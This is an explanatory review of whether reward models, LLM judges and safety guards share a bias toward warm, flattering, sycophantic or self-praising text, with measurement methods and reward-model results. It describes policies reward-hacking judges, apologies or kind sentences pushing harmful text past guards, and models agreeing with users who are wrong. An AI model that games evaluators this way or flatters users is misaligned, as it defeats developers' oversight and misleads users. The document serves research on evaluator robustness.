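# Positive and flattering text as a shared weakness of reward models, LLM judges and safety guards

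## Reward models, judges and guards, and the kinds of pleasing text

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that build LLMs cannot have people read all the output, so they use other models to evaluate much of it. A reward model scores replies numerically during training. An LLM judge grades or compares replies when developers test a system, and increasingly also during training. A safety guard classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe once the system is in public use. All three are learned evaluators, meaning trained models that score or sort text.

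A learned evaluator can respond to the style of a text as well as its substance. Reward models, LLM judges and safety guards may all favor warm, agreeable or admiring text, whatever else it contains. Testing this requires first distinguishing the three evaluators, which work in different ways, and the several kinds of "pleasing" text, which researchers often treat as one.

### Reward models

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to one prompt and a label marking which one the labeller preferred. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers write guidelines about what "better" means, typically some mixture of helpful, harmless and honest, and crowdworkers interpret them. The labeller can also be a language model, which is cheaper. In both cases, the label records which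 reply was chosen but not why. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that such labels are judgments, made under time pressure and with room for reasonable disagreement, and that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small part added at the end, a layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the labels through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

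P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model assigns an 82% probability to a labeller choosing A. If the label is A, the training penalty (minus the natural logarithm of 0.82) is about 0.2, and training barely changes the scores. If the label is B, the penalty is about 1.7, and training lowers A's score and raises B's much more strongly.

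The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A single raw score therefore means very little, and any test for a weakness has to compare scores for the same prompt. The formula also contains no term for truth or usefulness, so r can come to reward any feature that chosen replies tend to have. If the chosen replies in the data happen to be friendlier than the rejected ones, the model can easily lower the penalty by scoring friendly replies higher.

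Developers use a reward model's score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The policy can earn reward by exploiting a small bias in the score, so training can amplify that bias.

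### LLM judges

A developer can make a judge without special training by writing instructions for a capable general-purpose model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single reply, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two replies. A third format gives the judge a reference answer to grade against, which helps with factual questions it may be unable to answer itself.

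Lambert reprints an influential pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and finish with a verdict of A or B, or C for a tie. It also instructs the judge not to let the order of the replies, their length or the names of the assistants affect the verdict. It includes a general instruction to be objective but does not mention flattery or tone.

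Rubric grading replaces an overall impression with written criteria. In one example from Lambert's book, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. One of the rubric's ten items requires exactly five distinct artifacts, and another asks for "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity". A warm tone can raise the score on the second item, because whether language is engaging is a matter of taste, but it can't change the artifact count. Some rubrics also weight their items, including negative weights for common mistakes.

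Rubrics are useful for training as well as testing because they make it possible to train on tasks that have no checkable answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the growing interest in them. In rubric-based training, the policy writes several replies to a prompt, a judge scores each one against the criteria, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the highest-scoring replies, so the judge acts as a reward model. Judges can also supply the preference labels used to train a separate reward model, so the two overlap more than their definitions suggest.

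### Safety guards

A guard checks the requests sent to a deployed system, the system's replies, or both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical one. The guard takes in a written safety policy, a list of categories such as violence and self-harm, and the conversation. It returns a safety label, a category and, for replies, whether the model refused. Many guards use only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" for content whose harm depends on context. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

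The team trained this guard from ordinary Qwen3 chat models on more than 1.19 million samples. People labelled some of the samples, and several other Qwen models voted on labels for unlabelled ones. To keep the guard from learning misleading surface cues, such as treating the word "make" as dangerous, the team paired prompts like "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". But because chat models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, the team used a model without that training to write the unsafe replies. The safe and unsafe examples may therefore also differ in style, and a guard could learn that difference along with the harm itself.

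Guards make two kinds of error, which *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard, defines for requests: a false positive is a safe prompt that the guard flags, and a false negative is an unsafe prompt that it misses. The same terms apply to replies. Pleasing text fools a guard when it produces a false negative. However, the guard's decision doesn't show how far the text moved its rating. If a guard flags anything it rates above 50% likely to be unsafe, a kind sentence that lowers the rating from 60% to 40% lets the text through, but one that lowers it by the same amount from 95% to 75% does not. *GLiGuard* also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels in the test data.

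### Five kinds of pleasing text

Suppose a user writes, "I walk for twenty minutes every Sunday, and I think that covers me for the week. What does regular exercise do for you?" A plain answer might be, "Regular exercise strengthens the heart, improves sleep and lowers stress. Most adults should aim for about 150 minutes of moderate activity a week." Each sentence below could go before or after that answer.

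| Kind | Added sentence | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | "Here's to bright mornings and happy hearts everywhere!" | Pleasant feeling or good wishes, aimed at no one in particular |
| Flattery | "What a brilliant question; few people think about health as deeply as you do." | Praise of the user or reader beyond what is deserved |
| Sycophancy | "And you're right, your Sunday walk covers the whole week." | Siding with the user's view or hopes at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment |
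| Self-praise | "This answer is complete, accurate and grounded in the best evidence." | A reply's claims about its own quality or correctness |
| Safety-signalling text | "I'm not a doctor, so please exercise responsibly and seek professional advice." | Apologies, disclaimers and ethical remarks that usually accompany safe replies |

The sycophantic sentence contradicts the plain answer, which calls for 150 minutes. An evaluator that scores the longer version higher therefore rewards a tone and also lets an error pass. The other four sentences leave the exercise advice intact, although self-praise makes a claim that somebody could check.

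Researchers merge flattery and sycophancy more often than any other pair. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* with an arithmetic example. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it, that is sycophantic agreement, whereas repeating a user's correct answer of 6 is genuine agreement. Praise is separate, because a model can call the user brilliant in either case. They also count only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer, so that ignorance is not mistaken for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper from the same group, adds that a model may disagree with a user and still praise them excessively. It also distinguishes emotional validation from praise. For example, "I understand why you feel that way" accepts a feeling without rating the person who has it.

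*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reviews research on human conversation that makes a similar distinction. In that research, flattery means overt, excessive praise, while ingratiation can be subtler and work through conspicuous agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire for rating a chatbot separately on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (with items such as excessive flattery) and excitement. These correspond roughly to sycophancy, flattery and positive tone, though the researchers treat all three as parts of one broader trait.

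The labels in published tests do not always separate these kinds of text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a paper on biases in reward models and judges, illustrates sycophancy with a rewritten answer about exercise that opens "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", calls the subject amazing and ends by praising the user's insightful question. The answer combines agreement, positive tone and flattery, so if an evaluator prefers it, the result alone cannot show which of the three caused the preference.

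### What "shared" could mean

To call a weakness shared can be to make any of three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The loose claim is that each evaluator is vulnerable to some kind of pleasing text. A reward model might overrate replies that contain compliments, a judge might give an answer credit for praising itself, and a guard might pass a harmful reply that opens with an apology. Three unrelated experiments would be enough to establish this.

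The common-cause claim is that the weaknesses have one source, which might be the same preference data or the same base model. Finding all three weaknesses does not settle this. Testing the claim would require tracing how the evaluators were built or, better, changing the suspected cause and seeing whether all three weaknesses shrink.

The same-text claim is that one piece of text, added unchanged, raises the score from a reward model, a judge and a guard. For a guard, a higher score means a verdict closer to "safe". This claim is the most demanding in practice because testing it requires running identical items through all three.

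If the same-text claim is true, so is the loose claim. The common-cause claim and the same-text claim can each be true without the other. A single sentence might work on all three evaluators for unrelated reasons. Or one cause, such as training data in which good replies are also polite, might produce a preference for compliments in a reward model and for disclaimers in a guard, with no one sentence that works on both. The difference between the loose and same-text claims matters to anyone who uses one evaluator to check another. The second evaluator may well catch text that fooled the first if only the loose claim is true, but it offers no protection against text that works on both.

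### Measuring the effect

If a reward model scores cheerful replies higher on average than gloomy ones, that is only weak evidence that it favors cheerfulness. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) argue in *RATE* that the gloomy replies may also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, so a reward model that ignores sentiment could produce the same gap.

A controlled test therefore compares two versions of one reply that differ only in tone. The simplest method is to add a positive sentence to one version and, ideally, a neutral sentence of equal length to the other, since length may also affect the score. When the tone runs through the whole reply, researchers usually have a language model rewrite it, but the model tends to fix typos and formatting too. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. They make a cheerful reply gloomy, make the gloomy version cheerful again,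 and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites contain the model's incidental changes, so the effects of those changes cancel on average, provided that they are additive and do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Sycophancy is hard to test this way because siding with the user changes the content. Tests of sycophancy need questions with a known answer or some other standard of sound judgment.

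The skew rate is one of two measures that recur in this kind of work. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it for matched pairs as the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with the added feature. If a reward model scores the flattering version higher in 68 pairs out of 100, its skew rate is 68%. The measure does not account for the size of the preference, so a score difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 3.

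The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that change when text is added around an unchanged reply. If a judge is right about 80 replies out of 100 and the added text overturns 12 of those verdicts, the flip rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Judges can also change their verdicts from one run to the next for no visible reason. To reduce that noise, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, run the judge on each item three times without the added text and three times with it, and take the majority verdict from each set. For a guard, the natural equivalent is the share of correctly flagged unsafe texts that pass once a kind sentence is added.

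Some authors use "flip rate" differently. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the clean text, whether or not that earlier verdict was correct, so its flip rate measures stability. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a bare count of flips doesn't distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that caves in. Counting only initially correct verdicts avoids this problem.

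A skew rate is measured without a correct answer for comparison, and a fair evaluator's rate need not be 50%, because some warmth and praise are deserved, as is agreement with users who are right. When somebody writes in a panic about tomorrow's presentation, a reply that acknowledges the stress and suggests one practice run is arguably better than a curt one with the same advice. *Sycophantic Praise*, by Vennemeyer and colleagues, contrasts a five-year-old and an engineer who each solve a simple sum. Enthusiastic congratulations suit the child but look excessive for the engineer. The paper therefore counts only praise that exceeds what the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability would warrant.

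So the evaluator has to be compared with people who read the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues collect three human judgments per pair, take the majority and compute a human skew rate to compare with the evaluator's. They also count how often the evaluator and the human majority disagree on individual pairs, because equal skew rates can hide disagreement. If people preferred the warm version in 50 pairs out of 100 and a reward model preferred it only in the other 50, both skew rates would be 50% even though the two disagreed on every pair.

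Human readers are an imperfect standard because they may also enjoy undeserved praise, and their choices are part of what reward models learn from. An evaluator that matches the human skew rate adds no bias of its own on average, but it may still reward undeserved praise. There is still good reason to collect human perceptions, since Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy leaves them out.

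## Three views of what fools these evaluators

There are three ways to interpret evidence that pleasing text raises an evaluator's score. The common-cause view is that reward models, judges and guards come from the same sources and so share a preference for such text. The separate-cues view is that each evaluator has learned its own shortcuts, and warmth is only occasionally one of them. The warranted-warmth view is that many of the high scores are either correct or the same as people would give. Authors tend to defend parts of these views rather than a whole view, but the views imply different results for tests that researchers can run.

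### One source, one preference

Developers usually build an evaluator from an existing language model, and one model family can supply reward models, judges and guards. Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3, and *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) tested a Qwen3 model as a judge alongside a reward model built on that same model. If Qwen3 models had learned early on to associate warmth with good replies, all three evaluators would have started with that association.

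A preference for positive text can also spread through labels. Raters who prefer courteous replies pass that preference to a reward model, which passes it to a chat model. The chat model then serves as a judge or labels data for the next reward model or guard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that preference labels favor agreeable replies that affirm the user's position. But the paper calls this evidence mostly observational and says it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both together are responsible. Some datasets are also used for more than one kind of evaluator. The collection used to train the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied includes data from WildGuard, which is also the name of a guard model.

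*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that evaluators keep some of the biases of the models they are built on. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and words about love and friendship lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying models, before any reward training. The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, although larger preference datasets reduced it further.

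So an evaluator can inherit a preference from pretraining. But the preferences differ between the two families, which counts against the idea that all evaluators share a single one.

Other support comes from research on shared mistakes. Some overlap means nothing: two models that are each right 80% of the time will, if independent, both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this chance overlap:

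k = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

In the example, the overlap expected by chance is 68%, so an observed overlap of 84% gives k = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The version the researchers use also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. By this measure, more capable models make mistakes that are more alike, and the researchers warn that models may share blind spots with the models they supervise.

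Evaluators also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) finds that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models can share error patterns. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite their different designs, the two kinds often gave the same wrong verdicts. On graded criteria, they also agreed with each other more than with the human labels, though the researchers note that noisy labels, or a shared tendency to score higher or lower than people do, could produce that pattern. One consequence, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself.

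A policy can also learn tricks that work on more than one evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators at once kept gaining reward while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that strategies policies learned against one judge also earned high scores on widely used benchmarks that use other judges.

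However, little of this evidence concerns pleasing text. Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judgment error, where an evaluator lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see that a reply is wrong, from a judgment bias, where an irrelevant feature changes its verdict. Most of the work on shared mistakes is about judgment errors, and two evaluators can both be bad at chemistry without both being swayed by flattery.

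Evaluators may share a bias that runs in the opposite direction from the one this view predicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on decision models and LLM judges and found that both kinds changed their verdicts on the same prompts, but an emotional tone counted against a reply. The test pooled cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites, so it doesn't show the effect of cheerfulness alone, and the rewrites may also have made the replies less clear. Still, the result shows that evaluators can share a reaction to tone without favouring it. The claim that one preference for pleasing text runs through reward models, judges and guards is an extrapolation from the work cited here, and none of these authors makes it.

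### Different cues for different labels

The separate-cues view starts from the fact that training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, relevant or not.

Suppose that in a guard's training data 60 of every 100 safe replies contain an apology, because many of them are refusals, but only 5 of every 100 unsafe replies do. An apology then multiplies the odds that a reply is safe by 12, which raises a 50% chance to about 92%. A cheerful closing line that appears in 30 of every 100 replies of both kinds leaves the odds unchanged, so it doesn't help the guard tell them apart. In the preference pairs for a reward model, an apology might even count against a reply, since it often comes with a refusal to help.

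Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, come closest to this view. They asked LLM judges which of two replies was safer. They chose an apology as one of their test cues because chatbots so often apologize when refusing unsafe requests. If most safe replies in a labelled set begin with an apology, they argue, a judge's agreement with the human labels can't show whether it has recognized safety or only the apology. Most judges favored a reply when an apology was added to the front and the rest was unchanged, though at least one leaned the other way. A friendly offer of further help at the end made little difference to most of them.

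That last result supports the view less than it first appears to. The researchers picked the closing offer because it also commonly follows a refusal, so on the simple account it should have worked too. Whether a judge uses a cue must depend on more than how often the cue appeared with safe replies, perhaps on how strongly the two were associated or on whether a better cue was available.

The account also fits guards and reward models more easily than LLM judges, which often aren't trained on labels of their own. Its defenders would have to say that the chat model used as a judge learned its cues earlier, for example from text in which writers who say they have checked an answer are more often right. Such a model might give credit for a claim of correctness and ignore a compliment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does list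 self-praise among the exploits that appear when an LLM judge supplies the reward, but it also lists sycophancy.

Research on the models that write replies gives the view some indirect support. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate sycophantic agreement from praise, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides agreement by cause. A model may agree to avoid conflict, out of deference to apparent authority, or because it is uncertain, and each case may need a different remedy. A single sycophancy score measures how much a model agrees but not why. If producing pleasing text involves several mechanisms, scoring it may too, although studies of the models that write the text can't establish this on their own.

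Failures of transfer are more directly relevant. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained against a weak judge improved a great deal by that judge's scores but much less by those of a reference panel. The policy had evidently learned something particular to its judge. But the weak judge may have missed mistakes that the panel caught, in which case the result is weak evidence about style.

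No author claims that each evaluator's cues are entirely unique to it, or that warmth never matters. This view can also lead to the same conclusion as its rival. If polite chat models write most of the good examples for all three evaluators, politeness will correlate with the good label in every dataset, and each evaluator will separately learn to prefer it.

### Warmth that is right, or at least human

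An evaluator should favor a reply that congratulates a user on passing her driving test, and mark down a cheerful reply to a user whose dog has died. If it were tested only on happy messages, an evaluator that did both would appear biased towards positive tone, even though its scores were correct.

The reward models that Christian and colleagues studied show a trace of this sensitivity. The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models reverses when the question asks for the worst thing ever, which would not happen if the Gemma-based models simply scored words about love highly whatever the question.

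The same reasoning applies to agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Affirming a true claim is accurate rather than sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three conditions: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the reply moves towards it, and the reply gives up independent judgment in doing so. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement alone don't meet these conditions. But the definition does cover groundless praise and failure to correct the user, even when the reply contains no false statement.

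The second defense is that people respond the same way. A reward model is supposed to reproduce human preferences, so if people prefer the courteous reply, a model that also prefers it has learned what its developers intended. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred sycophantic replies roughly as often as people did, though LLM judges preferred them far more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find that preference data reward agreement unevenly, often most where it is appropriate, so raters do not favor it indiscriminately.

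Some of the remaining trouble may come from the instructions given to judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Even a judge that follows such a rubric faithfully will reward sycophancy. The team chose values that were likely to have this effect, so the experiment shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

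One defense can hold without the other, since raters may also enjoy undeserved praise. Neither does much to justify the bias in safety guards. Kind words around dangerous instructions don't make the instructions any less dangerous, so a careful reader should reach the same verdict with or without them. No one claims that all of the apparent bias is innocent. Even Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who come closest to this view, treat inappropriate agreement as a real failure and look for its causes.

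### What each view predicts

| Test | Common cause | Separate cues | Warranted warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between evaluators | The same warm sentence raises scores from a reward model, a judge and a guard, most of all if they share a base model or labels | Text that works on one evaluator usually fails on another, unless their training happened to favor the same cue | Evaluators agree in rewarding deserved warmth, and none rewards the undeserved kind |
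| Tone-only edits | Warmth brings a gain from every evaluator, whatever the subject | Warmth brings little; an apology works on a guard and a claim of correctness on a judge | Warmth brings a gain where it suits the question and a loss where it doesn't |
| Human baselines | Evaluators lean the same way, at or above the human rate | Evaluators depart from people in different directions and on different items | Evaluators stay close to human readers |
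| Repair | Changing the shared data or base model helps all three kinds | Each cue needs its own repair, and the benefit stays with the evaluator that received it | Blunt repair makes evaluators undervalue deserved praise and true agreement |

If the same flattering text raises scores from all three evaluators, we can't tell from that alone whether their errors have a common cause or the praise was deserved. Three evaluators with good judgment would all reward a deserved compliment, which would look like a shared weakness. A fair test needs to attach the same compliment to good work and to bad work. On the common-cause view, the compliment should raise the scores of both.

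For a related reason, human baselines may not show which view is right. If the shared preference came from human raters, evaluators that match the human rate would be consistent with both views. Telling the views apart would require a second standard, such as a known answer.

A repair that works on both kinds of evaluator can also be misleading evidence of a shared weakness. Zhou and colleagues retrained judges and reward models on examples in which the rejected reply had the irrelevant feature. The biases shrank, and the models largely kept their general ability. But the team retrained each kind of evaluator separately, as someone who holds the separate-cues view would recommend.

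### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and the first is whether each kind of evaluator shows the effect at all. Guards are the hardest case for the common-cause view, so a guard that passed harmful text after an apology but not after a cheerful greeting would support the view that the cues are separate. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Style Over Substance* that blind spots differ among safety judges and guards, so a result from one guard can't be generalized to the rest.

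If reward models, LLM judges and safety guards all show this weakness, testing whether the effects overlap requires running identical text through all three, with warmth that the reply's content doesn't justify. Researchers could also compare evaluators that share a base model with evaluators that don't. More overlap within model families than between them would suggest that evaluators inherit the weakness from their base model, though the families would need similar training labels for a fair comparison.

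A policy in training may or may not discover the weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. Chat models readily give compliments, so a policy could quickly find even a modest bias towards flattery, while it might never produce a stranger cue. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that training amplifies tricks that succeed on many prompts and suppresses those that succeed on few, because every prompt updates the same weights. The paper studies programs that check answers, not learned evaluators, but if the result carries over, a general preference for warmth is a greater danger in training than a cue that works only on one narrow kind of request. On the warranted-warmth view, a policy would learn to be warm where warmth fits, which is more useful.

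Developers may do harm when they try to remove the bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to disfavor sycophantic replies, the models moved further from human choices on that feature, because they had already preferred such replies slightly less often than people did. A lower preference for flattering text is therefore not enough to show that a repair has worked. The evaluator must also still reward replies that correctly tell a user she is right.

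## Whether reward models score positive and agreeable text higher

Reward models are easier to examine than LLM judges or safety guards because they give each reply a numerical score, which researchers can compare across thousands of replies. Evidence suggests that they reward positive words mainly when the question calls for them. They also favor replies that agree with users who are wrong, though some models do this much more often than others. Researchers don't yet know whether a compliment alone raises the score.

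### Every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues introduced the most exhaustive test of tone in 2025, and the study of inherited values later reused it. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word name for the greatest thing ever. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and most were near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Those built on Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama about 128,000, so the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which words might score well.

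A small Gemma-based reward model scored "LOVE" highest, closely followed by "felicity", "wonder" and "HOPE". A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The models differed more in their lowest scores. The Gemma-based model gave these to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama-based one gave most of them to fragments of computer code. Both also scored some words for minority groups very low, which is hard to explain by sentiment. The researchers suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected replies during training.

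To measure the effect of sentiment, the team matched the tokens against two word lists that psychologists use, one of which rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

A question about the greatest thing ever invites a positive answer. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher instead. On average, the slope was now steeper among negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this.

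The reversal counts against a blanket taste for positivity. Suppose that a reward model's score for a word has two parts:

score = fit(question, word) + b × positivity(word)

The first part measures how well the word answers the question, and b is a bonus for positive words regardless of the question. If b dominated, "love" would score higher than "cruelty" on both questions. The reversal shows that fit usually outweighs the bonus, but b could still be above zero. For example, suppose "love" fits the greatest-thing question better by 3 points and "cruelty" fits the worst-thing question better by 3 points. A 1-point bonus for "love" would make those gaps 4 and 2, so the winner would still change with the question even though the model had a small general bias toward positive words.

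Christian and colleagues noticed one possible sign of such a bias when they used a search algorithm to build longer high-scoring answers by swapping tokens. Answers stressing that the question is a matter of opinion scored well, especially when the question asked for the worst thing. The researchers suggest that this might reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment. The best answers the search found for the worst thing also scored lower than the best ones for the greatest thing, but this is weak evidence because raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

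A comparison with people gives somewhat better evidence, and suggests that reward models lean towards pleasant subjects more than people do. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They put "Universe" first among several thousand items, whereas the reward models placed it 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, and most of their other top choices were also pleasant or emotional, such as hope and happiness. However, the site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a question worded differently from the models'.

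Single-token tests also can't show how a reward model responds to a warm manner. Naming love as the greatest thing in the world makes a claim about the world but doesn't address the reader warmly, as "Lovely to hear from you!" does. A one-word answer has no room for a compliment, and it can't show whether friendliness makes up for a mistake elsewhere in a reply. The longer answers that the search produced contain hints. One answer about the best thing ever ended with "Cheers friend!", and one about the worst thing included "PHD HERE" and "This famous response WINS!", a claim of authority followed by self-praise. But the search optimized each string as a whole, so it is unclear how much any phrase contributed.

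### Agreement between models and the influence of the base model

Christian and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the EloEverything items resembled one another more than they resembled the human ranking, but still differed substantially. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means that they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the human ranking it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Sports bra" for one model and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another.

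Models that shared a base model also ranked tokens more alike. The base model alone accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much the models' token rankings differed. Much of that overlapped with the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, so the base model explained much less of the variation, though still some, after the researchers controlled for position.

In their 2026 follow-up on inherited values, Christian and colleagues extended the test to 54 versions of the question. For positive versions, about five of the ten highest-scoring words in the Gemma-based models concerned love, friendship or other relationships, and none concerned personal achievement or freedom. Relationship words also outnumbered achievement and freedom words in the Llama-based models, but by a smaller margin, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

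Training on more preference data weakens the leanings a reward model inherits from its base model but does not reliably remove them. When the researchers trained their own reward models, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored relationship words even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap. A clear gap also remained between two outside models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues point to parallel work by Murthy and others, who followed chat models through training and also found that differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear.

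The follow-up found that the reversal for relationship words did not extend to words about loyalty and sanctity. Gemma-based models ranked those words higher than Llama-based models did for both positive and negative questions. A reward model's preference can therefore change with the question for one group of words and stay fixed for another. Neither study tested which pattern friendly phrases follow.

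### Tone in complete replies

The best controlled evidence on longer text comes from Reber and colleagues, who applied their double-rewriting method to several high-ranking reward models. The estimated effect of sentiment was larger than simple comparisons of texts suggested, and the estimated effect of length was much smaller. So the higher scores for positive text do not seem to result from sloppy writing in the negative examples.

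However, their examples of changed sentiment come from film reviews. A rewrite turns "the worst movie" into "the best movie", which changes the reviewer's opinion of the film but doesn't make the reply friendlier to its reader. A reward model might score enthusiastic reviews higher because people who ask for a review often want an enthusiastic one, yet give no higher score for good wishes at the end of a tax explanation.

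*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes a preference for exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the formatting biases it tries to correct. An exclamation mark often makes a reply sound cheerful, but "Sure!" also tells the user that the model will do as asked, so the bias could come from a preference for replies that comply with requests.

Preference labels don't always favor a positive tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between a reply's sentiment and whether the labeller chose it (0.017), or between politeness markers and the choice (−0.007). Training a reward model on those labels would therefore do little to make it score polite replies higher in general.

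The near-zero averages may still hide opposite effects. If labellers liked warmth in replies about personal problems and disliked it in replies about programming, the two would cancel out. The paper makes the similar point that a feature that predicts little alone can improve a reward model in combination with others. These figures therefore weigh against a simple preference for positive tone in that dataset, but the preference could still depend on the subject.

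### Siding with a user who is wrong

The evidence is much clearer for sycophancy, because researchers can use questions with known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model. The questions covered school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and assorted reasoning tasks.

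For each reward model, the team first kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest without any hint. They then added a hint to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 72", and scored the possible replies again. The replies were bare statements of the form "The answer is 72", with no praise or friendly language, so the test isolates agreement from other kinds of pleasing text.

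| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 9.4 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 23.1 points |

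An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column of results and 100% in the second. Even the best model agreed with the user's mistake on nearly a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly without help. This result is hard to reconcile with the warranted-warmth view, since agreeing with a wrong answer is not what the user needs.

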